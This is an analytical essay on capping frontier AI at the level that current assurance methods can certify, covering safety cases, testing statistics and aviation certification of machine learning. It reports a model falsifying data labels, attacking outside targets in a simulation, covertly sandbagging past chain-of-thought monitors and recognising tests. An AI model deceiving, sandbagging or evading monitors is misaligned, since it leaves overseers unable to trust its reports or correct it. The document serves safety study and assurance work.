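# Capping AI capability at the level current assurance methods can certify

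## The idea of capping AI at the level that can be assured

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed two principles for safety standards that all leading AI developers would share. The first would limit how smart superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) becomes relative to people, though the limits can move as safety techniques and human abilities improve. The second would require a developer to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds, which are defined levels of ability that trigger a safety requirement.

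Together, the principles describe a capability cap, a limit on how capable, autonomous or general an AI system may become. The cap is the highest level at which current methods can show that a system is safe, and it rises as those methods improve. It matters mainly for frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability yet reached. OpenAI's text is short and leaves open most of how the cap would work. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, who co-wrote the text, called it a high-level idea whose details will matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

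### Three options

People who take the dangers of advanced AI seriously can choose from roughly three policies. The first is to build freely, so that developers decide how far to go. They may test their systems, but no test result obliges them to stop. The second is to halt the development of more capable models, with or without a stated condition for resuming. The third, a middle option, is to let developers build up to the assured level, the highest capability for which current methods can support an acceptable case for safety.

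Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) proposed a halt in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that has long warned of human extinction from AI. Signatory states would stop dangerous advances in capability until development could continue without catastrophic risk, but would keep today's safe applications in use. In the US Congress, Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban superintelligent AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). A halt with an exit condition, like the one in the draft agreement, is close to a cap, and whether the two differ in practice depends on what level of capability can be assured today.

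Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, set out the same choice in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wrote that not building AI loses the benefits or leaves the technology to authoritarian states, and that building it too fast is reckless, so his company had looked for "a middle way". At that point he meant careful building, competition between companies over safety, and a slower pace, which is looser than a cap. His sequel of 30 November came much closer to a cap. It contains five principles for legislation. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), one of them would let the authorities stop the training or deployment of a model that reaches a given capability level without meeting the safety and security standards for that level.

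The idea is a few years older than these texts. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, point to the frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind first published in 2023 and 2024, each of which ties stronger security and deployment controls to capability thresholds. Each company wrote its own framework and applies it to itself. Safety campaigners had their own version in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025), which proposed a way to keep highly advanced AI under human control. The proposals changed in November 2026, when the heads of two leading developers asked in the same week for limits that would also bind their competitors.

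### The terms

Capability is what a system can do and how well it does it. A pocket calculator is more capable at long division than almost any person. Generality is the breadth of tasks and subjects in which a system is competent. A family doctor has more of it than a surgeon who operates only on hands. Autonomy is how far a system chooses and carries out actions without human approval. A robot vacuum cleaner that picks its own path round the furniture has some autonomy. A satnav has very little, because it only proposes a route for the driver to follow.

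These properties can come apart. A chess program is superb at one thing and does nothing until someone starts a game. Much of the worry about advanced AI concerns systems that score high on all of them at once, because that combination would let a machine replace a person outright. Toh and Jain grade autonomy in five steps, which gives a feel for the range:

- Level 0: the system only answers direct prompts.
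- Level 1: it uses tools within a single turn, and a human confirms.
- Level 2: it carries out plans of several steps with human checkpoints.
- Level 3: it works for long periods with delegated authority over actions in the outside world.
- Level 4: it can acquire resources, start further agents or change its own deployment.

The remaining terms come from older industries. Assurance is the evidence and argument that justify confidence that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. For a passenger lift, this would include load tests on the cable and the maintenance record of the brakes. Certification is a formal decision by an authorised body that the assurance meets a set standard. The inspector's signed certificate on the wall of the lift records such a decision. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a given system is safe enough in a given setting. A bridge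 owner who wants to admit forty-tonne lorries might argue, with evidence for each claim, that the girders carry that load with a margin, that inspectors would catch corrosion in time, and that a barrier keeps heavier vehicles off.

The words "in a stated use" matter in these definitions because evidence that a model is safe as a writing aid does not show that the same model is safe when running a company's servers overnight.

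### The argument for the middle option

The reasoning rests on three premises:

1. A system that nobody has assured may do catastrophic harm.
2. Current methods can assure some systems.
3. Those systems have value.

Supporters of the cap conclude that developers should build and use the systems that current methods can assure, and hold back the rest until the methods improve. This conclusion also depends on an assumption they seldom state, that avoiding the danger is worth the delay.

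The case against building freely rests on the danger of unassured systems. The premise is only that they "may" cause harm, which is enough if the harm is very large and nobody can rule it out. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but published his essay on restraint in his own name, argues that safety work takes time, and that developers fail if at some stage they lack the time to make sure the next generation of systems will not destroy humanity. He thinks a company that runs a meaningful risk of killing everyone if its safety case is wrong should offer a case at least as detailed as those for nuclear power or commercial flight. He also thinks the law should forbid the company to proceed until a neutral third party certifies that it has met clear standards. Readers who find loss of control fanciful will reject the premise, and Carlsmith says his essay is not for them.

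The other two premises are arguments against a halt, and they are weaker than they look. One is that systems below the cap are valuable. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, but he means AI in general, including systems that do not yet exist. If the cures need systems above the assured level, they are not a reason to cap AI at that level.

Bounded AI is a more precise version of this premise. It represents systems as points in a space with one dimension for each ability. One region of this space contains dangerous combinations of abilities, and a boundary marks where the great benefits begin. The hope is that systems that are very strong in some abilities and deliberately weak in others can cross that boundary without entering the dangerous region. AlphaFold, the program that predicts the shapes of proteins, is an encouraging example because it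 is very useful to biologists and will not cause a catastrophe on its own. But the hope is a conjecture. In medical research, or in software on which lives depend, much of the ability that does good is the same ability that does harm, so there may be little room for systems that are both highly beneficial and safe. Where people cannot be sure that a system lies below the dangerous region, the idea also requires that they can notice trouble early and interrupt the system in time.

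The remaining claim is that current methods can assure at least some systems worth having. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that he believes AI can be built safely and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Amodei never explains why he believes this, or why he would find out in time if it were false, and asks him for a much better safety case. This objection is fair for future frontier models, but it is less damaging to the cap, which requires only that present methods can assure some useful systems, perhaps narrow or closely supervised ones. If the cap relies on this weaker claim, though, it may be far below what developers want to build, and possibly below what they have already built.

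### The rule as an inequality

Let C stand for the capability of a system and A(t) for the assured level at time t. A developer may build or use the system only if

C ≤ A(t).

The assured level is written with a t because it changes over time. It rises when researchers find better ways to test, monitor or understand models. It can also fall, for example when someone discovers that a trusted test misses the behaviour it was supposed to catch. It may not keep pace with C. OpenAI reports that models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. It therefore wants the criteria for passing the first threshold to concentrate on monitorability, meaning how well overseers can tell from a model's reasoning and actions what it is doing and why.

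A single number for C is a simplification. If the cap also covers autonomy and generality, it needs a limit on each or a rule about which combinations are acceptable. Assurance always refers to a stated use, so each use has its own A(t). OpenAI's candidate for a common scale is perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, together with other evaluations. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), had argued for the measure eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Lower perplexity means a more capable model, so the cap would set a minimum perplexity.

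The SAFE AI Foundation in the United States made a similar proposal, with an inequality of the same form, in an August 2026 technical report. Toh and Jain of the foundation describe its SAFE AI Operating Point as an upper bound on capability and autonomy beyond which humans cannot keep effective control. They write the rule as C ≤ C_max and hold that nobody should build or deploy a system above the bound, regardless of who would have access to it.

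C_max is the point at which people lose control, whereas A(t) is the point beyond which evidence of safety is lacking. If the assurance methods are sound, A(t) lies at or below C_max, and any systems between the two are ones that people could control but cannot yet show to be controllable. A cap at A(t) forbids those systems for now, while a cap at C_max would allow them. Nobody knows where C_max is, however, and Toh and Jain attach no number to it. A(t) is also hard to find, but researchers can work on it by examining the methods they have.

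### What the rule needs in order to work

Someone has to determine A(t), which requires assurance methods, a standard for what is acceptable, and a body with the authority to certify that a system meets that standard.

The cap also requires someone to measure C, and a limit on training requires them to predict it before the model exists. Toh and Jain list three indicators. Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is known in advance but is a coarse measure, and its relationship to capability changes as algorithms improve. Scores on standard tests become less informative when the questions leak into the training data or when every model gets nearly everything right. Evaluations of dangerous capabilities are the most accurate of the three, but they are also the most expensive and can't be run until there is a model to evaluate.

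C must then stay where it was. Fine-tuning, new tools and longer reasoning can all make a model more capable after its assessment.

These uncertainties eat into the room below the cap. Suppose that a developer's forecast of capability may be too low by as much as e, and that the finished model may later gain as much as g. To be safe, the developer has to aim for a forecast value F such that

F + e + g ≤ A(t).

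If A(t) is 70, e is 5 and g is 10 on an invented scale, the developer can aim no higher than 55. Better forecasting would let the developer build a stronger model even if assurance did not improve.

Finally, competitors need a reason to comply. OpenAI says that it makes consequential safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards, and that its September pause in training and evaluating its most capable models hurt its competitive position. Carlsmith distinguishes restraint by one actor from restraint by several acting together. A developer with a lead can use it for safety work, but only until the lead runs out, and developers that keep racing still pose the danger it was trying to avoid.

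### Limits on training, internal use and release

"Build or use" covers training, internal use and general release, and a cap can apply to any of them. Anthropic limited all three in the autumn of 2026. IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* reports that the company moved the start of training for its next model from November to January, limited internal use of another model while tests continued, and postponed the general release of some advanced models that had not met the standards it thought necessary.

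A limit on training is the strongest, since nobody can steal, misuse or lose control of a model that does not exist. It is also the hardest to set correctly, because it depends wholly on a forecast of the model's capabilities. A limit on internal use applies after training, when testers can examine the actual model. But by then the model can be stolen, and the developer will be tempted to use it to develop its successor. A limit on release keeps the model from most people who would misuse it, but does not restrict what happens inside the company.

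The growth in Anthropic's own requests shows the difference. In June 2026, Anthropic asked in *Policy on the AI Exponential* for the government to have the power to block or deter the deployment of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe. According to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Amodei's November proposal would apply earlier in a model's development. Companies would have to assess the risks before they begin training or internal deployment, and regulators could block either of those as well as a commercial release.

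Who may use a released model, and on what terms, is another separate question. Toh and Jain would restrict access in steps as a system's capability, its autonomy and the stakes of the field where it is used increase, and widen access as the system demonstrates its safety. They point out that a ceiling on capability alone leaves every ability below it open to everyone, including those that are harmless with most users but dangerous with a few.

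A delay that ends on a fixed date is not a cap either. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines "pacing the frontier" as moderating when AIs above a specified capability level are developed, which a developer can do just by setting dates. Anthropic is trying out such a rule. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research meant to make the next one more capable, though Mynavi News notes that safety and security research may continue with models Anthropic has cleared for internal use. The restriction ends after 14 days regardless of what the researchers have found. The training delay works more like a cap, because Anthropic says it will extend the delay if its safety and security work falls short in January. Amodei's proposed law would combine the two approaches, with a waiting period of 60 to 90 days that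 the regulator could extend.

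## What current assurance methods can and cannot vouch for

Finding the assured level A(t) requires examining the arguments a safety case can contain and where each one fails. The UK nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), and engineers have since used them for railways, aircraft and offshore platforms.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains why safety cases fit AI badly. Engineers of an aircraft control system work to a specification and can list the ways each part may fail. Nobody writes a full specification of a large language model's behaviour. Its developers train it on a simple objective, such as predicting the next word, and find out afterwards what it can do, so most of the evidence about it has to come from experiments on the finished model.

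### Kinds of safety argument

*Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) uses a robber and a diamond to explain the main arguments that an AI system is safe. The diamond is safe if the robber is an infant and cannot steal it (inability), is in jail (control), or is someone who does not steal (trustworthiness). The owner might also take a security chief's word that it is safe (deference).

An inability argument is the claim that a model could not do the harm in question even with every safeguard removed. The evidence is that the model fails dangerous-capability tests even after testers have tried hard to make it pass. Clymer and colleagues think such tests are practical and can be strong enough to support a safety case alone, but they rate their scalability as weak, which on their scale means that the argument does not apply to systems able to automate half of all cognitive work, by economic value,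 in a large economy. For any one hazard, the argument can stop working much earlier, when a model passes the tests for that hazard.

A control argument holds that restrictions placed around a model prevent harm it might otherwise do, and its evidence comes from people trying to defeat those restrictions. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) points out that this argument becomes hard to defend once the model's abilities are comparable to those of human experts.

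In a trustworthiness argument, the developer concedes that the model could do the harm but argues that it will not. The evidence comes from how the model was trained and how it behaves when it has a chance to misbehave. This argument can in principle be made at any level of capability, and *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* expects safety cases for sufficiently advanced systems to depend on it. But the evidence becomes harder to interpret as models get better at recognising tests and controlling what they reveal. Relying on the judgement of a credible AI adviser, known as deference, does not avoid this problem, because someone must first establish that the adviser is trustworthy.

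As AI capability rises, developers lose the evidence that is easiest to gather and must rely on evidence that nobody yet knows how to make conclusive.

### An inability argument, step by step

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out a detailed inability argument for cyberattacks. Developers at the time relied largely on such arguments. The template is still useful for seeing how much has to be true before a model's failure on a test counts as evidence of safety.

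The top claim in the safety case by Goemans and colleagues is that releasing the model creates no unacceptable cyber risk. They split it into a claim about conventional attacks and a claim about novel ones. Because nobody can test for an attack that nobody has thought of, they address novel attacks with monitoring after release, a procedure for revising the safety case, and an emergency plan for taking the model offline. They admit that harm may arrive faster than the monitoring can catch it, and that a company has strong reasons not to withdraw a product. Withdrawal does not work for an open-source model, because other people hold copies.

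The claim about conventional attacks takes five steps:

1. Describe the routes to harm. Each route combines an attacker, a method and a target. In the worked example, a technically literate person without security expertise uses the model to find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure. The developer tests the easiest routes, on the reasoning that a model of no use there is unlikely to help with harder ones.
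2. Choose safe tasks that stand in for the real thing. The template uses capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to find a hidden string in a practice system.
3. Set a pass mark. It should separate what the non-expert can do from what a "cybersecurity apprentice" can do, preferably after trials with real people.
4. Run the tests, with the model working alone, under human supervision, or in the hands of human volunteers.
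5. Show that the results reflect the most the model can do.

The last step is the most delicate, because testers may not try hard enough or the model may underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. To address the first problem, Goemans and colleagues want testers to add tools, improve the prompts and fine-tune the model (train it further on worked examples) until more effort brings little improvement. In 2024 they treated sandbagging as hypothetical and thought the models of the time were very unlikely to be capable of it. They relied mainly on fine-tuning as evidence against it, though they noted that fine-tuning can fail to bring out an ability the model has.

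They also suggest that future versions attach a probability to each claim. If each of the five steps independently has a 90% chance of holding, the whole argument has only a 59% chance. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl and colleagues (2024) sketched a similar inability case but did not claim that it would be sufficient or sound, even for near-term systems.

OpenAI can no longer make this argument for GPT-6 Astra, the model it released in September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra meets the company's Critical threshold for cyber capability. Without expert guidance, Astra found unknown flaws in a widely used browser and built a working attack on the official release in a total of 41 hours. Attacking a hardened operating-system kernel took it less than 12 hours. OpenAI has also retired its internal capture-the-flag tests, the kind of task the 2024 template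 depends on, because models now score too close to the maximum for the results to be useful. OpenAI also can't make the argument for its models that autonomously attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July.

Developers can still make inability arguments for some other hazards. OpenAI treats Astra as possibly able to help a novice create a known biological threat. It does not treat the model as able to help an expert develop a new one, because Astra stayed below the indicative threshold on all four current tests of that ability. These conclusions depend heavily on how the company sets thresholds and scores the tests. It set three of the four thresholds with the help of a survey of 14 outside experts, and it says setting them is difficult. On a different test, of practical laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63%, below the 80% threshold, but 90% when OpenAI counted every refusal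 as a correct answer.

### What failure-free tests prove

Trustworthiness arguments need evidence that a model rarely or never misbehaves, and here statistics sets a limit. Suppose that a system fails with probability p on each trial and that the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failure in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

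(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Three hundred trials without a failure therefore show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 1%.

Strict targets take far more testing to verify. US aviation guidance allows failures that would prevent safe flight and landing no more than once in a billion flight-hours (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*). Showing such a rate by testing alone takes about three billion failure-free hours, or some 340,000 years for a single system. Ricky Butler and George Finelli concluded for this reason, in a 1993 paper on life-critical software, that testing could not establish reliability at that level. They also considered running several separately written versions of a program side by side, but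 this did not solve the problem because nobody could show by experiment that the versions would fail independently.

An AI developer can accumulate test hours faster than an aircraft maker, because a million copies of a model running at once would log three billion hours in about four months. For a developer with enough computing power, the number of hours required is less of an obstacle than it was for Butler and Finelli. It is harder to make the trials independent and similar to real use. All the copies share the same flaws, and a million runs on similar prompts may amount to testing one situation a million times.

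Apollo Research, an outside organisation, tested Astra for deception. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. When the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would do, it falsified none in 20,000 runs. By the 3/n rule, the failure rate with that prompt is below 0.015%, but the rate without the explanation was 0.17%, more than ten times as high. A bound obtained under one prompt does not apply to another prompt, let alone to another kind of work.

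### Models that recognise tests

Some AI models can distinguish tests from ordinary use. This ability, known as evaluation awareness, undermines the assumption that a model's behaviour in tests is a fair sample of its behaviour in use.

Consider a model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test. If it recognises a fraction r of the n tests, only n(1 − r) of them carry information about how it behaves otherwise, and the bound on its failure rate in real use becomes

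3 / (n(1 − r)).

If the model recognises half the runs as tests (r = 1/2), 20,000 clean runs count as 10,000, and the bound only doubles. As r approaches 1, the runs provide almost no evidence, however many there are. Even this correction is optimistic, because it assumes that the unrecognised tests are typical of real use. The value of r is also unknown. Testers can count the runs in which a model writes that it may be in a test, but that count misses the runs in which it notices and writes nothing.

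Apollo found that Astra voiced such awareness in 41.1% of samples at the second-highest reasoning setting in its results, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5. At the highest setting, Astra's rate was 50.6%. Given this awareness and the short testing period of three days, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way about Astra's alignment.

Tests built from ordinary work arouse less suspicion. OpenAI took 54,218 real coding tasks from its own staff and had both Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, produce the next step in a simulated environment. Astra voiced awareness of being tested in 9.6% of cases and Sol in 2.8%. An automated monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had voiced suspicion, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than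 Sol. This is the right check, and it counts in Astra's favour, but it cannot exclude tasks where a model was suspicious without saying so.

Evaluation awareness can also make evidence of danger harder to interpret. The UK government's AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult cybersecurity exercises in a simulation where internet access appeared to be on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. Astra often considered in its reasoning that the environment might be a simulation. If it attacked only when it believed that nothing was real, the result is less alarming, but the institute could not yet tell whether this was the case. The institute added that in earlier incidents, other companies' models had wrongly described real environments as simulated before taking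 harmful actions.

### Falling monitorability

If test results are ambiguous, overseers can try to read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning that current models write out before they answer or act. In Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture alarms* (2026), one expert said that reading this reasoning was one of the only ways investigators could piece together the July attack on Hugging Face. It can also help overseers distinguish a model that cannot do a task from one that is pretending it can't.

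OpenAI found that Astra's chains of thought are harder to monitor than Sol's because they are shorter and more often lack the evidence a monitor needs. Astra can also control its chains of thought when instructed to. When OpenAI gave models instructions about their reasoning, such as to avoid certain words, Astra complied in 60.9% of cases, Sol in 16.1% and GPT-5.5 in 1.7%. These figures are for chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Astra also depends less on written reasoning. The UK institute estimated that, without any, Astra has a 50% chance of solving mathematics problems that take a person about 31 minutes. The equivalent estimate for Sol was under 4 minutes. The institute warned that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its figure.

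One of OpenAI's experiments bears on the last step of the inability argument. The company told both models to do badly on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge and to hide that they were doing so. A monitor reading only the chains of thought caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate errors but fewer than 11% of Astra's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra if the model tried to sandbag covertly. Goemans and colleagues could treat this ability as hypothetical in 2024, but a released model can now do it when asked. A high score on a dangerous-capability test still proves ability, but a low score is weaker evidence of inability than it used to be, even on the biological tests where Astra stayed below the threshold.

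Other findings are more reassuring. Astra hid its sandbagging only when instructed to, and when OpenAI merely told it about the monitor in that experiment, it hid nothing. OpenAI found no sign that Astra can conceal long reasoning inside innocent-looking text. Monitors that were also given the model's actions usually did much better, though they were still poor at catching sandbagging. Astra also behaved better than Sol in most of the tests. In one, OpenAI placed an unauthorised shortcut beside extremely hard hacking problems, and Sol attacked the shortcut in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none. OpenAI cited this better behaviour as its reason for confidence in the release, which is a trustworthiness argument with safeguards added. It also acknowledged that a zero in that test does not establish that Astra would respect every boundary in real use.

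The outside testers claimed less. The UK institute said Astra has capabilities that could let it evade monitoring. But it had not tested whether Astra does so successfully, had not finished its tests on longer autonomous tasks, and made no claim about how well the model can be monitored overall.

The reason monitorability fell matters for a cap. OpenAI is fairly sure that Astra's greater control over its reasoning does not come from the model's new architecture. The commentary *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* expresses doubt about this. If the architecture is the cause, developers could avoid it and keep their models readable. If the loss comes with capability itself, each stronger model will be harder to assure, and A(t) could fall while C rises. OpenAI says it will not accept further loss of monitorability beyond a limit unless it has new ways to demonstrate good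 behaviour, but it did not state the limit when it released Astra.

### Proofs and interpretability

Formal verification would avoid the sampling problem. It is a mathematical proof that a system meets a precise specification for every input in a defined range, so it does not matter whether the system recognises a test. However, it can prove only a narrow range of properties for neural networks. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues used a new method, Reluplex, to prove properties of experimental collision-avoidance networks for aircraft. Each network had 300 artificial neurons and about 13,000 parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Later tools have handled image classifiers with millions of parameters, but they typically prove only that tiny changes to a given picture will not change its label.

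Frontier models are hard to verify formally, partly because they have many billions of parameters. A proof also needs a specification, and nobody has a mathematical definition of "does not help an attacker" that covers every conversation. The software around a model is a more promising target. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety policies of twelve developers and credited Amazon with using formal methods to verify some of its security measures. Such a proof can support the claim that a thief cannot easily copy the model, but not claims about what the model will do for an authorised user.

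Interpretability research tries to work out what a network is computing from its internal numbers. In principle, this could reveal a hidden ability or aim that tests miss. In 2024, Jason Gross and colleagues came close to a certificate when they used such an analysis to prove minimum accuracies for small networks resembling language models, whose only task was to pick the largest of a few numbers. Lee and colleagues say that the internal mechanisms of large networks are not interpretable in causal terms. OpenAI is investigating monitors that read a model's internal activity, as a possible replacement for reading its chain of thought. For now, interpretability can add evidence to a safety case for a frontier model, but it cannot certify the model.

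### How much risk is acceptable

None of these methods gives a value for A(t) until someone states how much risk is tolerable. If one failure in 1,000 tasks is acceptable, 3,000 representative trials without a failure are enough. If the limit is one in a million, it takes three million, so a model with a given test record may be under the cap by one standard and over it by the other. The unit matters as well, because a model that fails only once in 10,000 tasks would still fail a hundred times a day if it carried out a million tasks daily.

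Other industries set numerical limits on risk. In the UK nuclear industry, Koessler and colleagues report, a risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. AI developers have mostly avoided such figures. Stelling and colleagues found that none of the twelve policies specified both the probability and the severity of tolerable risk. OpenAI's policy defined severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses, but left unclear what probability of such harm the company would accept. The policies of OpenAI and Anthropic also allowed them to judge their safeguards partly by what competitors do, so the tolerated risk could rise across the industry without anyone deciding that it should.

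Estimates of AI risk are so unreliable that a numerical limit can give a false impression of rigour, so Goemans and colleagues chose a limit in words. Koessler and colleagues propose a compromise. Companies would first state a tolerable level of risk, for instance how much a model may add to the chance that terrorists acquire a biological weapon. They would then work out which capabilities, with which safeguards, would push the risk past that level, and use those capabilities as decision thresholds. The risk figure would inform the thresholds but not mechanically determine them.

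This seems the most workable basis for a cap for now, since testers can measure capability better than they can estimate risk. But testing cannot determine how much danger to accept in return for the benefits. Clymer and colleagues would set the permitted probability lower as the possible harm grows, with the strictest limit for outcomes such as the total disempowerment of humanity. Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimacy to set these limits. They also warn that any numerical limit gives companies an incentive to understate their own risk.

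## How aviation limits machine learning to what can be certified

Aviation regulators have set numerical limits on risk for decades, and they now have to apply them to machine learning, in which a program learns its behaviour from examples. They restrict where an aircraft maker may use such a program, but not how good it may be at its task. The restrictions depend on how much the program decides without a person, how much harm its failure could do, and whether engineers know how to gather evidence about the kind of learning it uses.

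### How regulators certify ordinary flight software

Certification starts with engineers working out what would happen if each function of an aircraft failed. They assign each failure to one of five severity classes. In large passenger aircraft, the class determines how often the failure may occur. It also determines the software level, which sets how many objectives developers must meet under DO-178C, the guidance on flight software that the US standards body RTCA published in 2011. One objective is to show that the tests cover every requirement.

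| Effect of the failure | Highest acceptable rate per flight-hour | Software level | DO-178C objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic: many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion | A | 71 |
| Hazardous: serious or fatal injury to a few people on board | 1 in 10 million | B | 69 |
| Major: possible injuries, much more work for the crew | 1 in 100,000 | C | 62 |
| Minor: slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 | D | 26 |
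| None | no limit | E | 0 |

The rates apply to whole systems. Engineers can estimate how often a pump or a sensor fails, because hardware wears out at rates they can measure. Software does not wear out, and testing can't establish a rate of one failure in a billion hours, as Butler and Finelli argued. DO-178C therefore attaches no failure rate to a software level. Developers show that they specified, wrote and checked the program with a rigour that matches the severity class. Regulators accept this as sufficient evidence that the software is safe, a judgement based largely on the good record of such software in service.

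Much of the work is tracing. If a warning must sound when the aircraft is below 500 feet with its landing gear up, developers link that requirement to the lines of code that carry it out and to the tests that check them. They also trace the code back to the requirements, and must remove or justify any code that serves none. At level A, the tests must also show that each condition can change the outcome on its own. The landing-gear warning needs three tests to show that it sounds when the aircraft is low with the gear up, but not when it is low with the gear down or high with the gear up.

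### Why a trained network does not fit

This method doesn't work for a neural network, because the network's behaviour depends on parameters that nobody wrote. The code that runs the network is a short routine that multiplies and adds, so a handful of test images may exercise every line and reveal almost nothing about whether the parameters are right. It is also impossible to trace an individual parameter to the requirement it serves.

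Often nobody can write the requirement either. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer mention seeing in poor visibility and predicting the best flight path as problems that conventional engineering cannot readily solve. An engineer can't write down which pixel values make up a runway in fog, so she trains a network on thousands of pictures of runways. The pictures take the place of the requirement. If none of them shows a runway under snow, a requirement is missing, and no reviewer will find the gap by reading the code.

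In 2018, Congress told the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to plan research on certifying new technologies. The FAA's later *Certification Research Plan for AI Applications* acknowledges that existing software practices contain no assurance requirements for the data-driven part of machine learning. The agency's *Technical Discipline* page on the subject rules out relying on traditional design assurance for such systems.

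### The European levels of application

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sorts uses of AI by how they divide the work between person and machine. In a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) describes four levels:

- Level 0: the system collects and analyses information in the background, with no direct user and no link to a decision.
- Level 1: it helps a person take in information or decide. A display that marks the runway in a camera picture would belong here.
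- Level 2: it decides or acts automatically while a person oversees it.
- Level 3: it operates with little or no human intervention in real time.

The blog post *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), which summarizes the opening chapters of EASA's latest draft guidance, divides the levels more finely. At Level 2, a person keeps full control and can override the system at any moment. At Level 3A, a person watches from a distance and steps in when the system raises an alert. At Level 3B, no human takes part, and EASA discusses using an independent system for oversight.

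These levels are separate from the severity classes. A Level 1 display can be dangerous if pilots trust a wrong altitude, while a Level 3 drone over an empty field may do little harm. EASA therefore considers both the level and the severity class when it decides how much evidence to ask for.

### Learning assurance, step by step

EASA's substitute for tracing requirements into code is learning assurance, which moves the burden of proof to the data and the training. For a camera system that helps pilots find the runway, the whole process would look roughly like this:

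1. The maker states the function and the operational domain, meaning the conditions in which the system may work. These could be daylight, visibility above five kilometres and paved runways at least 30 metres wide.
2. The maker assesses what a failure could do. The answer sets an assurance level, which determines how deep the later steps must go.
3. The maker shows that the training data cover the domain, with correct labels and enough variety in weather, runways and angles of approach.
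4. Engineers train the network. They show that it works on pictures it has never seen (generalisation) and that small changes in a picture do not upset the result (robustness).
5. Engineers install the trained network on the aircraft's computer and verify that it still behaves as it did in the laboratory.
6. Designers work out the pilot's part, including alerts, a way to override the system, and explanations short enough to use in flight.
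7. The operator monitors the system in service for declining performance and for conditions that the data did not cover.

Engineers usually draw software development as a V, with requirements going down one side and tests coming up the other. EASA adds a second V for data and training, which makes a W. EASA also managed MLEAP, a research project to find practical ways to show that data are representative and that a model generalises and is robust. It reports that the project identified some methods and tools and turned the W into a proposed development pipeline.

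According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, EASA treats the operational domain as a "proxy" for traceability. Engineers can't show which rule produced an output, but they can show that the output arose in conditions they had prepared the system for. This is weaker evidence than a link from a requirement to a line of code, which a reviewer can follow. Coverage of a domain is a statistical claim, and it fails if the description of the domain omits something important, such as low sun behind the runway. EASA accepts that nobody can verify every behaviour of a learned system and aims to keep the remaining uncertainty within bounds.

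### What the European texts cover so far

EASA has extended its guidance in stages, much as regulators let twin-engine aircraft fly further from an airport as their engines proved reliable. In March 2024, it published Issue 02 of its concept paper, which has no legal force. The paper covered applications at Levels 1 and 2, but not yet Level 3 or reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards.

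Proposed rules followed on 10 November 2025, when EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07 in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. According to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*, the proposal covers Levels 1 and 2 and only supervised learning (from labelled examples) and unsupervised learning (from patterns in unlabelled data). EASA left reinforcement learning, knowledge-based systems, hybrids and generative AI for later. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that public comments closed in March 2026 and that EASA had still not published its responses in September. A second proposal will adapt the general rules to particular areas of aviation.

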